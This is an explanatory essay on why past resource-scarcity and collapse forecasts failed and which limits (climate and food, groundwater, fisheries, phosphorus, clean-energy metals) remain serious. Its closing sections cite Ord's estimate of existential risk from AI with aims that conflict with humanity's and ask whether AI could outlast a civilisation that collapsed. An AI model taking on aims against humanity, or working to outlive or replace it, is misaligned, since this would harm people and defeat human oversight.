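Even a clear upward trend in prices would be weak evidence of collapse. At $91 a barrel, the world's oil costs about $3.3 trillion a year, a little under 3 per cent of world output. If the price doubled and people used just as much, oil would cost under 6 per cent of output. That would cause a recession in many countries and hardship in poor ones. In the World3 model, industry collapses when resource extraction takes up half or more of its capital. Share of output and share of capital are different measures, but the price record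 shows no shift on that scale.

A good's small share of spending can understate its importance, though. Farming makes up only about 4 per cent of world output, yet losing half the harvest would do far more damage than a 2 per cent fall in income. An essential good is cheap while it is abundant, but its price would rise steeply in a sudden shortage. Past prices are therefore much better evidence against gradually worsening scarcity than against a sudden collapse in supply.

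Prices also reflect only the dangers that buyers and sellers know about and have a reason to act on. Criticizing Barnett and Morse's method in 1990, the economist Richard Norgaard argued that if traders don't know a resource is scarce, its price will reflect their ignorance. The lack of a reason to act matters most where nobody owns the resource. Off Newfoundland, fishing companies earned money for each cod they landed and nothing for leaving one to breed, so the price of cod gave them no reason to stop before the stock collapsed. Most carbon dioxide emitters are in a similar position, since they pay little or nothing to use the atmosphere as a sink.

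## Why did scarcity forecasts fail, and could the reasons stop holding?

Past failures of scarcity forecasts are reassuring only if their causes persist. Some causes, such as the way buyers respond to high prices, could last for centuries, but others were one-time gains. A defender of the collapse premise can fairly ask how much the forecasts' failure depended on those gains.

### Reserves are a working inventory

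The simplest mistake was to divide a mineral's reserves by yearly use and treat the result as the number of years left. The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates in *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) that the world had about 280 million tonnes of copper reserves in 1970. Mines have since produced 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million tonnes.

Reserves grow because companies keep confirming new ore as they mine what they have. Confirming that a body of rock holds profitable ore takes years of costly drilling and sampling, and a company gains little by doing this for ore it won't dig up for 40 years. Meinert, Robinson and Nassar (2016), in *Mineral Resources*, report that most companies stop drilling once they have 20 or 30 years' supply, and that some large mines have had about 20 years' supply left for more than a century. They compare reserves to the food in a refrigerator,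 which would soon run out if the household didn't keep replacing it.

The number of years a metal's reserves would last reflects how far ahead mining companies plan. According to the Association for Science Education, copper reserves stayed between 26 and 61 years of output from 1950 to 2012. At the 2025 rate of mining, today's reserves would last about 43 years.

But growing reserves don't prove that copper is plentiful, just as a full refrigerator doesn't show that the shop is well stocked. Estimates of geological resources are a better guide. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Copper* that in 2015 the world had 1.5 billion tonnes of identified copper still in the ground and perhaps 3.5 billion tonnes undiscovered. Meinert and colleagues projected that mines would have to supply 750 to 990 million tonnes between 2012 and 2050, and judged that identified resources, which they put at 2.1 billion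 tonnes, were twice what was needed. Their total appears to include 600 million tonnes already mined, so what remains is closer to one and a half times the high end of projected demand. That still makes exhaustion by 2050 very unlikely, though it doesn't guarantee that copper will be cheap.

### How people respond to higher prices

Some forecasters assumed that consumption of a metal would continue on trend until the metal ran out. They left out the responses to higher prices that Julian Simon stressed: people look for new deposits, use less, recycle and switch to other materials.

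Copper has many substitutes. Flanagan lists aluminium for power cables, plastic for water pipes and optical fibre for telecommunications. Scarcity was only one reason for these changes. Telephone companies adopted fibre largely because it carries far more data, so part of the reduced pressure on copper supplies was a lucky side effect of better communications technology.

Recycling old products such as pipes and motors supplies only about 5 per cent of the copper used in the United States, partly because the country exports much of its old scrap. Scrap of all kinds supplies about 30 per cent, but most of that is offcuts from factories.

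Mining poorer ore means moving more rock. A tonne of copper takes at least 50 tonnes of ore if the ore is 2 per cent copper, and at least 200 tonnes if it is 0.5 per cent. Arndt and Philibert (2025) argue that better methods have let mines use poorer ore without needing much more energy.

Pessimists were wrong to leave technology out of their forecasts, but technology has not always outpaced depletion easily. Livernois (2009) reports in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* that better technology alone would have raised productivity in Canadian asbestos mines by 76 per cent between 1953 and 1982, but declining ore quality reduced the gain to 13 per cent. The paper also reports that the cost of finding natural gas would have risen by about 22 per cent a year without new technology, and still rose by 2.7 per cent a year with it.

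### Hotelling's rule

In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out how the price of a depleting resource should behave if its owners can see scarcity coming. Someone who owns oil in the ground can sell it now and earn interest on the profit, or wait and sell it later. If the profit per barrel is going to rise more slowly than the interest would, owners will sell now, which pushes today's price down. If it is going to rise faster, they will wait, which pushes today's price up. The market settles when both choices pay equally well, so the price minus the cost of extraction must rise at the rate of interest:

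price in year t = cost + (price today − cost) × (1 + r)^t

Suppose oil sells for $50 a barrel, costs $30 to extract, and the yearly interest rate r is 5 per cent. The $20 profit must grow to $21 next year, so the price rises to $51, or only 2 per cent. After 50 years the profit is about $229 and the price about $259. Scarcity therefore raises the price slowly at first but eventually accounts for most of it.

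If markets worked like this, prices would rise for decades before a resource ran out, giving buyers time and a reason to switch. But the rule assumes that owners know how much is left, compete with one another, are sure they will keep their property, and face constant extraction costs.

Actual prices have often behaved differently. Livernois reviews research on eleven major fuels and metals between 1870 and 1990 and finds that none of their real prices clearly rose throughout. There are several reasons:

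- **Cheaper extraction.** New methods lowered costs, which could outweigh any rise in the profit due to scarcity.
- **Unexpected discoveries.** In 1987 the USGS saw no more than a 5 per cent chance that 222 billion barrels of oil remained to be found and developed. Over the next two decades the world pumped 478 billion barrels, yet proved reserves rose from roughly 900 billion to more than 1,000 billion. Additions were therefore more than twice the amount that had seemed so unlikely.
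- **Market power.** A dominant producer can set a high price at the start, which then rises more slowly. In Canadian nickel, the part of the price due to scarcity was probably no more than 5 per cent, and the main producer's power over the market mattered much more.

The rule did better in a study of centuries-old trees in the American Pacific Northwest. Logging companies bid for the right to cut the trees, so their bids were a nearly direct measure of the net price. The bids implied a believable interest rate of 8.6 per cent, but prices varied so much that the test was unlikely to disprove the rule even if it were false.

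Hotelling may never have expected the simple rule to describe mines. *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool* (2020), from the French national research agency CNRS, reports on a study of his papers by Roberto Ferreira da Cunha and Antoine Missemer. They found that he had devised the rule by 1924 for abstract assets, and knew that extraction costs rise as a deposit is depleted. Rising costs can make a resource too expensive to extract long before it runs out.

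Livernois also simulated a price that followed the rule over 100 periods, but with falling costs, four surprise discoveries and small random shocks. An economist who saw only the first 50 or 60 periods would find little sign of scarcity, although the price rises steeply later. A long record of flat prices is therefore compatible with serious scarcity later, but the simulation isn't a forecast for any real mineral, because Livernois chose when the discoveries would stop.

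### More food and fewer children

The famine forecasts failed mainly because harvests grew faster than forecasters thought possible. In the early 1960s, farmers couldn't get much more wheat by adding fertiliser, because the heavier heads of grain made the tall stalks fall over. The American agronomist Norman Borlaug, working in Mexico, bred short wheat with stiff stems that could hold the extra weight. Breeders in the Philippines did the same for rice.

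These varieties, grown with fertiliser and irrigation, began the Green Revolution. India harvested about 12 million tonnes of wheat in 1965 and 20 million in 1970. Worldwide, a hectare of cereals now yields about three times as much as in 1961. *Has the world survived the population bomb?* (David Lam, 2023) finds that food production has continued to grow faster than population since 2011.

Higher food prices were only part of the reason for this result. Governments and American charitable foundations paid for much of the breeding, and governments also subsidised fertiliser and guaranteed farmers a price for their grain. A similar success in future would depend on someone paying for the research well before the shortage.

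Birth rates fell too, from about five children per woman worldwide in the 1960s to about 2.2 today. As countries grow richer, fewer children die, so parents need fewer births to be confident that some will survive. Children also spend longer at school and less time earning, while women have more opportunities for paid work and better access to contraception. In South Korea the rate fell from about six in 1960 to less than one. Birth rates can also fall without high incomes, as in Bangladesh, where the rate went from nearly seven around 1970 to about two while the country was still fairly poor, with the help of a large family planning programme.

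Paul Ehrlich was roughly right about population growth, so falling birth rates can't explain why the famines forecast for the 1970s didn't happen. Lower birth rates matter more for forecasts that extended the growth of the 1960s far into the future. If the population stops growing, living standards can rise with much smaller increases in food and materials.

### Warnings that people acted on

Some forecasts fail because people act on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict these gases and later phased them out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

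In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes predicted that the world would run short of wheat within a few decades unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed a way to do this in Germany, where a factory opened in 1913. Their process now helps to feed roughly half the world. Crookes's appeal was one motive for developing it, and another was that the same chemistry supplies explosives.

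Ehrlich's admirers make a similar claim for him, and it is partly true. Hot Air's *The peculiar blindness of experts* (2019) quotes the journalist David Epstein, who credits regulations that Ehrlich and others demanded with helping to clean up air and water. But when *The Population Bomb* came out in 1968, Indian farmers were already growing the new wheat and fear of famine was already affecting policy. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson sent American wheat to India on condition that India speed up family planning, according to *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health*. In The Conversation's *A long fuse*, a historian judges that Ehrlich's book had only a fleeting impact and may even have harmed the population movement.

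Anyone who credits a warning with preventing a disaster needs evidence that people acted because of the warning and that their action was large enough to matter. Without this requirement, any failed forecast could be defended by claiming that it prevented the disaster it predicted.

### Experts with one big theory

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasting, in which about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions (Gardner and Tetlock 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

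Tetlock found that experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their qualifications or politics. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to many subjects and often described outcomes as certain or impossible, did worse than guessing. "Foxes", who combined several approaches and spoke in probabilities, did modestly better than guessing. According to Epstein, the foxes' advantage was greatest on long-range predictions.

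The hedgehogs in Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* included both sides of the scarcity debate. A passage from the book, reproduced in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, mentions pessimists who thought we were running out of everything and optimists who thought we could find affordable substitutes for everything. Hedgehogs tended to ask for more time when their predictions failed.

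One objection is that the study tested the wrong kind of prediction. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), the economist John Cochrane argues that nobody can predict events unconditionally, but that experts with one main theory can be good at saying what would follow from a particular change. His distinction applies to much of the writing on scarcity. The claim that industry will decline if growth continues and nobody finds substitutes may be sound, even though a forecast of decline by 2015 is not.

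Most of Tetlock's questions also concerned politics and economics over ten years or less. Very rare disasters hardly affect scores in such a study, because almost none occur while it is running. His results therefore give little guidance on the chance of collapse over a century, but they are a reason to distrust anyone, on either side, who is certain about it.

### Can ingenuity replace anything?

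Simon believed that scarcity corrects itself because people create resources. He called the human mind the ultimate resource, since a material becomes useful only when someone works out how to use it. Crude oil was of little value until people learned to refine it. A larger population has more people to think of solutions to a shortage, and the solutions usually leave everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened. On this view, past success in overcoming shortages wasn't luck, so people should expect it to continue.

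Kelly (2013), in *Why a collapse of global civilization will be avoided*, argues that ingenuity overcame each of the dangers predicted by Malthus, Jevons and peak oil theorists. Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2013), in *Future collapse*, reply that about 850 million people were seriously undernourished, whereas the whole world had only about a billion people in Malthus's day. That is a terrible amount of suffering, but it was about 12 per cent of the population in 2013, so it doesn't show that the risk of hunger had grown. Their warning that climate change could reduce future harvests is a stronger point.

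The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen made a deeper objection in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). Energy doesn't disappear when people use it, but it becomes less useful. Burning coal can drive an engine, but no invention will let us run one on the slightly warmer air left afterwards. His former student Herman Daly added that machines usually work alongside nature and can't replace it. For example, adding boats won't increase the catch once a fishing ground is empty.

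Daly and Georgescu-Roegen were attacking a common assumption in economic models, including those that Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz developed in the 1970s. A simple version looks like this:

output = machines^0.8 × resources^0.2

In the formula, output stays constant if resources fall to a thousandth of their former level and there are 5.6 times as many machines. Daly objected, roughly, that a cook with almost no flour can't make the same cake by using more kitchen equipment. Economists can reply that output includes much more than cakes, and that a phone can replace a camera, an alarm clock and a shelf of maps while using less material. The formula may work well for modest cuts in resource use, but nobody has evidence that it holds when resources nearly vanish.

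The physical limit on metals is fairly loose, because people can recover much of what they have used if they have enough energy. Georgescu-Roegen worried that metals would become too thinly scattered to recover, but recovering scattered metal also depends largely on energy, which the sun constantly supplies.

Sunlight limits growth in energy use, although the supply is over 5,000 times what humanity used in 2013. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would increase tenfold every century and exceed that supply in less than 400 years. Daly and Georgescu-Roegen are therefore right that physical growth must end. But it could level off, and the limit is so far above current use that it gives no reason to expect a collapse soon.

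Ecosystems are harder to replace. In *The effect of two billion more people*, Grossman (2025) challenges Lam's optimism, citing falling water tables, shrinking topsoil and estimates that species are dying out at a thousand times the normal rate. In *Rapid population growth continues and food production may decline with global warming*, Stan Becker objects that Lam's account of success virtually ignores the rest of the living world.

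These losses matter even to someone who cares only about people. A farmer who pumps groundwater faster than rain replaces it can have record harvests while using up the water that future harvests need. Part of the growth in food supply may therefore reduce future harvests, and harvest figures alone don't show how large that part is.

### What survivors can learn from survival

People can study the record of failed forecasts only because their civilisation hasn't collapsed. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each face ten resource crises, and each crisis has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out the civilisation. About 350 will survive. If the chance is only 1 per cent, about 900 will. In both cases, historians in every surviving civilisation will see ten warnings and no collapse, so they can't work out from that record alone how dangerous the crises were.

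Some philosophers reply that survival is still evidence of low risk, because a civilisation is more likely to survive if the risk is low. Others think people can't treat their own survival as evidence, since they could never have observed the alternative. The dispute is unresolved but matters less for scarcity than for a disaster that would kill everyone.

Most of the failed forecasts described events that would have left plenty of witnesses. If 200 million people had starved in the 1970s, billions of others would have known about it, so the absence of such a famine is evidence against the forecast. Survivorship bias affects only our estimate of the chance of a collapse so complete that nobody would be left to study it.

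Norse settlers abandoned Greenland in the fifteenth century, and the Maya deserted many of their southern cities several centuries earlier. Researchers dispute how far scarcity was to blame, but such cases show that people don't always find solutions in time. A modern country can import food and knowledge much more easily than those societies could, but the world as a whole has nowhere to import them from.

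### Which explanations will last?

Some of the past gains in crop yields can't be repeated. The best new wheat varieties put about half of their above-ground weight into grain, compared with roughly a third in older ones. Breeders probably can't raise that share much above 60 per cent, because the plant still needs leaves and a stem. The first dose of fertiliser on a poor field also increases the harvest far more than the fifth. Breeders can still improve crops in other ways, such as making them more resistant to heat and disease, but we shouldn't assume yields will triple again.

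| Why forecasts failed | Lasting or one-off? | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters mistook reserves for the whole stock | A lasting flaw in the method, though correcting it adds no ore | Companies could stop finding enough ore to replace what they mine |
| Higher prices increased supply and reduced use | Lasting, where someone owns the resource and buyers pay its full cost | New mines take 10 to 30 years, and recent discoveries have lagged behind spending on exploration |
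| The Green Revolution raised yields | Mostly one-off, although crop research can continue | Limits on plant growth, water shortages and a hotter climate |
| Birth rates fell | A one-off change with lasting effects | A large and sustained rise in births |
| People acted on warnings | Repeatable, but never automatic | Disbelief, delay or a conviction that nothing can be done |

These explanations are also less independent than they look, because most of the successes since Jevons's time relied on abundant fossil fuels. Oil and coal power the machines that dig and crush poorer ores, natural gas provides the hydrogen for most nitrogen fertiliser, and fuel or electricity pumps water to crops. If energy became much more expensive, several of these safeguards would weaken together. Most of them could continue if solar and other low-carbon sources can replace fossil fuels at a similar cost. Past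 success makes that switch more believable but doesn't guarantee it will happen in time.

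## Which resource and environmental limits remain serious?

Most of the remaining serious limits involve things nobody owns, such as fish in the open sea and the air's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide, so rising prices do little to protect them.

### A warning that came true

Fishing fleets had caught northern cod off Newfoundland for more than four centuries before foreign factory trawlers arrived in the 1950s. Annual catches had rarely passed 300,000 tonnes, but they reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and then fell steeply. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and government scientists expected the cod to recover.

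The scientists relied heavily on trawlers' catch per hour to estimate the cod stock. Cod gather in dense shoals, and a trawler with sonar can move from one shoal to the next. If half the shoals disappear but the crew still finds one every day, its daily catch stays the same and the stock looks healthy. Inshore fishermen, who wait for the cod to come to them, noticed smaller catches in the mid-1980s. Biologists working for them reported in 1986 that the official estimates were too high.

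By 1989 the government's own scientists agreed and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister allowed 235,000, because a deeper cut would have closed fish plants. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, when the spawning cod stock had fallen to a few per cent of its early 1960s level.

When the government closed Newfoundland's northern cod fishery, about 30,000 people lost their jobs, according to Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026), and the province lost about a tenth of its population over the next decade. Cold water may have killed some of the cod, but most researchers mainly blame overfishing. The government had planned to close the fishery for two years but did not fully end the closure until 2024.

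In June 2026 Canada's fisheries department declared northern cod healthy and raised the quota by 55 per cent to 59,000 tonnes, compared with a limit of 266,000 in 1988. Part of the stock's improved rating comes from the department's decision in 2023 to lower the level below which it calls the stock critical. Fagan (2026) reports in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* that cod off Newfoundland's south coast are at their lowest level on record and show no sign of recovery.

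This was a disaster for Newfoundland, but the 1988 quota was only about 0.3 per cent of the world's fish catch, and shoppers elsewhere bought other fish. Newfoundland's fleet later earned more from crab and shrimp than it had from cod.

### Groundwater, soil and phosphorus

The High Plains, or Ogallala, aquifer lies under parts of eight American states and waters much of their maize and wheat. *Tapping unsustainable groundwater stores for agricultural production in the High Plains Aquifer of Kansas* (David Steward and colleagues, 2013) estimates that farmers had pumped 3 per cent of the water in the Kansas portion by 1960 and 30 per cent by 2010, and would pump another 39 per cent by 2060 on existing trends. Rain replaces only about 15 per cent of what farmers pump, and a drained aquifer would take 500 to 1,300 years to refill.

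A farmer who saves groundwater can lose it to a neighbour's pump, so nobody gains much by saving alone. In one Kansas district, farmers agreed on a shared limit from 2013. Jillian Deines and colleagues (2019) found that they pumped 31 per cent less than they otherwise would have, mostly by irrigating more carefully rather than abandoning fields. Scott Jasechko and colleagues (2024) studied wells in about 1,700 aquifers and found that groundwater decline had accelerated in 30 per cent of them, though some others had recovered.

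Irrigated land grows about 40 per cent of the world's food, and by one estimate, about 20 per cent of irrigation water came from shrinking aquifers in 2000. If all that water vanished at once and harvests fell in proportion, the world would lose roughly 8 per cent of its food. In practice, aquifers fail at different times, and farmers can often grow something with rain alone. But the losses would fall heavily on places such as north-west India, where many people have few other ways to earn a living.

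Soil erosion also varies widely from place to place. No scientific study supports the popular claim that the world has only 60 harvests left. *Soil lifespans and how they can be extended by land use and management change* (Daniel Evans and colleagues, 2020) estimated how long erosion would take to remove the top 30 centimetres of soil at sites around the world. On conventionally farmed land, 16 per cent of soils would lose that layer in less than a century. Where farmers used conservation methods, such as cover crops and terraces, 39 per cent would take more than 10,000 years to lose it.

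Every crop needs phosphorus and nothing can replace it, but known reserves of phosphate rock would last roughly 300 years at today's rate of mining. The US Geological Survey estimates them at about 74 billion tonnes. In 2009 Dana Cordell and colleagues predicted that production would peak around 2030, but they used reserve figures that proved far too low. A reassessment of Morocco's deposits soon helped to raise the world total from about 16 billion tonnes to 65 billion. Morocco holds about two-thirds of today's reserves, so a political crisis could cause a shortage long before the rock runs out. Farmers can also recover phosphorus from manure and sewage.

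### Climate and food

Climate change threatens many harvests at once. Andrew Hultgren and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, studied six staple crops in more than 12,000 regions and measured how farmers had coped with heat. They estimate that each extra degree Celsius of warming reduces world production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day. If emissions stay very high, they expect yields in 2100 to be about 24 per cent lower than they would be without climate change. Better seeds and methods could still make those yields higher than today's.

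The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming this century, roughly 1.4 degrees more than now. By Hultgren's figure, that further warming would cut the food supply by about 170 kilocalories per person per day, or under 6 per cent. The loss would be manageable if it were spread evenly, but poor families already spend much of their income on food, and a bad year can be far worse than the average.

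The greater danger is that several major farming regions fail in the same year. Large bends in the jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere, can bring heat to one region and floods to another for weeks. Kai Kornhuber and colleagues (2023) found that climate models reproduce these bends well but underestimate the damage they do to harvests. Governments can then make a shortage worse. In 2008 the price of rice roughly tripled within months despite a good harvest, largely because exporting countries restricted sales and importers panicked.

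Warming could also exceed these projections. Forests and soils absorb a large share of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but heat, drought and fire can turn them into sources of it. According to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research now ask whether models overestimate how much carbon dioxide forests and soils will keep absorbing.

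### What crossing a planetary boundary means

That warning comes from the 2026 edition of PIK's yearly assessment of "planetary boundaries". In 2009 a group of 28 scientists proposed limits for nine processes that help keep the Earth roughly as it has been since farming began. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that people have now crossed seven of these limits. Climate change, damage to living nature, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, and synthetic chemicals are in the high-risk zone. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in a zone of increasing risk. The ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their global limits.

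Risk increases beyond a planetary boundary, but crossing it doesn't cause immediate collapse. For carbon dioxide, the boundary is 350 parts per million and the high-risk zone starts at 450. The concentration in the air passed 350 in the late 1980s and had reached 423 in 2025, according to PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025). World population and food supply have grown a great deal since the late 1980s, but much of the harm from carbon dioxide is delayed.

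Countries can also go back, as they did with the ozone layer after crossing that boundary in the 1980s.

A boundary also differs from a tipping point, at which a small change sets off a large and often irreversible one, such as the loss of an ice sheet. Critics have often confused the two. *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2017), a reply by the framework's main authors, says they assume most of the nine processes have no global tipping point and place boundaries short of the few they think exist. But PIK's own glossary calls the boundaries "thresholds", so the critics are only partly to blame for the confusion.

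Other objections are harder to answer. According to Discover, an editorial in *Nature* praised the attempt when the first version appeared but called most of the exact values arbitrary. The limit for synthetic chemicals is zero releases without adequate safety testing, so crossing it shows that regulators have fallen behind, but not how much harm the chemicals do. The oceans narrowly crossed the acidification boundary in 2025, at 2.84 against a limit of 2.86 on the scale PIK uses, after PIK had raised the limit.

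Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological solutions, argues in Scientific American's *Walking the Line* that such limits can be "dangerously misleading" locally. For example, farmers in China could often use less nitrogen fertiliser without losing yield, while many in Africa need more. A single global limit can't settle who should cut back, but farming adds about 165 million tonnes of nitrogen a year and the boundary is 62 million, so total pollution is far above a cautious level.

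### Are there enough minerals to replace fossil fuels?

Simon Michaux, then a researcher at the Geological Survey of Finland, argued from 2021 onwards that the world lacks the metals to switch away from fossil fuels. By his calculation, one generation of equipment would need about 4.5 billion tonnes of copper, when reserves were 880 million. If the switch were physically impossible, climate change would be much harder to limit and an energy shortage would eventually follow.

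Much of the metal in Michaux's estimate goes into batteries, because he assumed that power grids would store four weeks of electricity for periods of weak wind and sunlight. With 12 hours of storage, grids would need one fifty-sixth as many batteries. Most energy planners use batteries for gaps of a few hours and cover longer ones with hydropower, long-distance cables, spare capacity or stored fuel. Michaux has since tested shorter storage times.

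He also repeats the old mistake of using reserves for comparison as if they were the whole supply. Geologists estimate that identified and undiscovered copper total about 5 billion tonnes, which is enough to cover even his extreme figure, though mining nearly all of it would be extremely difficult.

Seaver Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Future demand for electricity generation materials under different climate mitigation scenarios*, reached a very different result. They calculated the materials needed for power stations, wind turbines and solar panels in 75 scenarios up to 2050, and total demand did not exceed reserves in any of them. Production of a few materials, such as the rare earth metals in turbine magnets, would have to grow quickly. But they left out batteries, vehicles and power lines, so their study can't by itself refute Michaux, whose largest numbers come from batteries.

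The International Energy Agency includes those uses in its *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025*. It found that existing and planned copper mines would fall about 30 per cent short of demand in 2035 under current policies, and that China was the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals it studied, with an average share of about 70 per cent. These are problems of investment and trade. They could make the energy transition slower and more expensive, but they don't show that it is impossible. Manufacturers are also changing which minerals they use. Nearly half of the electric car batteries sold in 2024 contained no nickel or cobalt.

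### How severe is each limit?

The table ranks the limits roughly from most to least dangerous.

| Limit | Likely result | What could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and food | Repeated regional disasters, with some chance of global collapse | Several major harvests fail together, and export bans or war follow |
| Groundwater | Regional disaster where farms depend on one aquifer | Drought in the regions that would make up the shortfall |
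| Fisheries and other ecosystems | Regional disaster, sometimes lasting decades | Damage spreads from one ecosystem to others |
| Soil | Higher costs, and regional disaster on thin or steep land | Fertiliser becomes too expensive to make up for lost topsoil |
| Phosphorus | Higher costs and sudden shortages in poor countries | A main exporter cuts off supplies |
| Metals for clean energy | Higher costs and delay | The delay keeps fossil fuels in use for longer |

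Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of global collapse. The food system has some spare capacity, because about 36 per cent of crop calories go to animals and another 9 per cent mostly to fuel. People could eat much of that in an emergency if governments acted quickly and kept trade open. But Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022) warn in *Climate Endgame* that researchers have neglected warming of 3 degrees or more, so the lack of a well-studied route to collapse is only weakly reassuring.

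None of these limits looks likely to cause human extinction. Extinction would require conditions that kill people in every climate, including small groups who could live on a tiny fraction of today's harvest.

### The case that industrial civilisation must end

Tom Murphy, the physicist who writes Do the Math, thinks that assessing dangers separately misses the point, because they all operate together. His argument runs roughly as follows:

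1. Energy use can't keep growing. At about 2 per cent a year, waste heat alone would bring the Earth to boiling point in some 400 years.
2. Stopping growth isn't enough, because present use already depletes metals, soils, aquifers and wild places.
3. Renewable energy will be hard to build in time. Panels and turbines take energy to make, so a society that waits until fuel is scarce must cut its energy use further in order to build them.
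4. Countries will compete for what remains, and most people will deny the problem until it is too late.
5. So modern industrial society will end in a drastic fall in energy and resource use per person.

The third step depends on how long equipment takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy a year and its fuel supply shrinks by 2. If solar panels take one year to produce the energy used to build them, replacing those 2 units takes another 2 units up front. If they take five years, it takes 10. Panels now usually take about a year, although storage and power lines add to that. Murphy also wrote in 2021 that replacing the existing energy supply would take over a century at the recent pace of construction, but by 2024 the world was installing about four times as much solar power a year as in 2020.

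Some of his other claims are overstated. He wrote that forests and wild spaces had halved in 60 years and would be gone in another 60. This can't be right for forests alone, since PIK estimates that 59 per cent of the original forest cover remains and that losses have slowed. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie argues in *Not the End of the World* (2024) that deforestation peaked in the 1980s and carbon dioxide emissions per person around 2012, and that people can raise living standards while doing less damage. Falling emissions per person are evidence against the idea that industry can only do more harm as it develops, though they haven't yet stabilised the climate.

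Murphy's argument is much stronger over thousands of years, which is the period he cares about. At today's rate of mining, 5 billion tonnes of copper would last little more than two centuries. Over 10,000 years, a society would have to recycle nearly all its copper or do without it. Mining therefore cannot continue at today's rate, but people could reduce it gradually.

He also does not predict human extinction. In Do the Math's *Metastatic Modernity Launch*, he writes "Modernity ≠ Humanity", and explains that modernity must fail but humanity need not. One of his readers pointed out that Rome and imperial China were successful civilisations that used a tiny fraction of today's energy.

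The economist Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, goes further and calls industrialisation the start of humanity's final phase. He compares it to a cancer that needs several rare mutations before it can grow. He thinks industrialisation needed at least six "hard steps", such as useful science and cheap energy, and that world output before 1700 should therefore have risen with the sixth power of time. When he fitted the historical estimates, he got a power of 0.6. He then constructed a new series of output figures that would give six, so the resemblance to cancer in those figures comes from how he constructed them.

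Naudé takes one of his deadlines from the Doomsday Argument, which treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. On that assumption, there is an even chance that the roughly 117 billion people born so far make up at least half the total, which would leave at most 117 billion still to be born. At 134 million births a year, they would all be born within about 873 years. Philosophers dispute this method, including Ken Olum, whom Naudé cites. Olum argues that a person's existence is itself evidence for a larger total, which would cancel the argument's conclusion. The calculation also doesn't take resources into account.

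His other main deadline, like Murphy's, comes from waste heat. Naudé writes that economic growth of 1.8 per cent a year would boil the oceans in about 400 years, but his calculation uses 2.3 per cent growth in energy use. At 1.8 per cent, it would take nearly 530 years. He also writes that a superintelligent AI could raise economic growth to 35 per cent a year, which would boil the oceans 26 years after the AI's invention. With the 31.5 per cent growth in energy use that his formula requires, it would take 30 years.

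The assumption that energy use would keep growing until the seas boiled matters more than the arithmetic. Naudé himself calls this assumption "heroic". The United States used slightly less energy in 2023 than in 2000, while its economy grew by about 60 per cent. However, it now imports more goods made with energy used abroad. Naudé is also wrong to apply the heat limit to all renewable energy, because a solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. If growth relied on such panels, land would run out and energy use would level off long before the oceans boiled.

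Naudé makes a stronger case when he cites evidence that people use 1.7 times what nature can renew each year. But Blomqvist and colleagues (2013) found in *Does the Shoe Fit?* that all of the global excess came from carbon dioxide, which the method converts into the area of forest needed to absorb it. The figure is therefore another reason to worry about climate change, not evidence that the world is about to run out of farmland.

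He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6. Ord defines this as extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, including a collapse from which people never recover. He estimates the risk at about 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and from other environmental damage, and at 1 in 10 from AI with aims that conflict with humanity's. These are one philosopher's judgements, but anyone who relies on them has far more reason to fear AI as a successor than to fear resource shortages.

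## Could AI survive a resource collapse that humanity could not?

The most serious remaining limits threaten food, water and a stable climate. Although computers don't need food, AI could not at present outlast a disaster that ruined human civilisation, because it depends on an industrial economy that people run.

### What AI depends on

Data centres, which run AI and other online services, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is 1.7 per cent of the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours given in IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). They used 17 per cent more than in 2024, and those built mainly for AI used 50 per cent more. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand.

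Getting that power to the chips takes a great deal of equipment. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, power lines, memory chips and advanced packaging (which joins chips together) as bottlenecks for new data centres. By 2027 a rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Almost all of that power turns into heat, which a cooling system has to remove. Data centres also need copper for wiring, about 27 tonnes per megawatt by one often-quoted estimate. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus needs about 27,000 tonnes, or roughly 0.1 per cent of what the world mines in a year.

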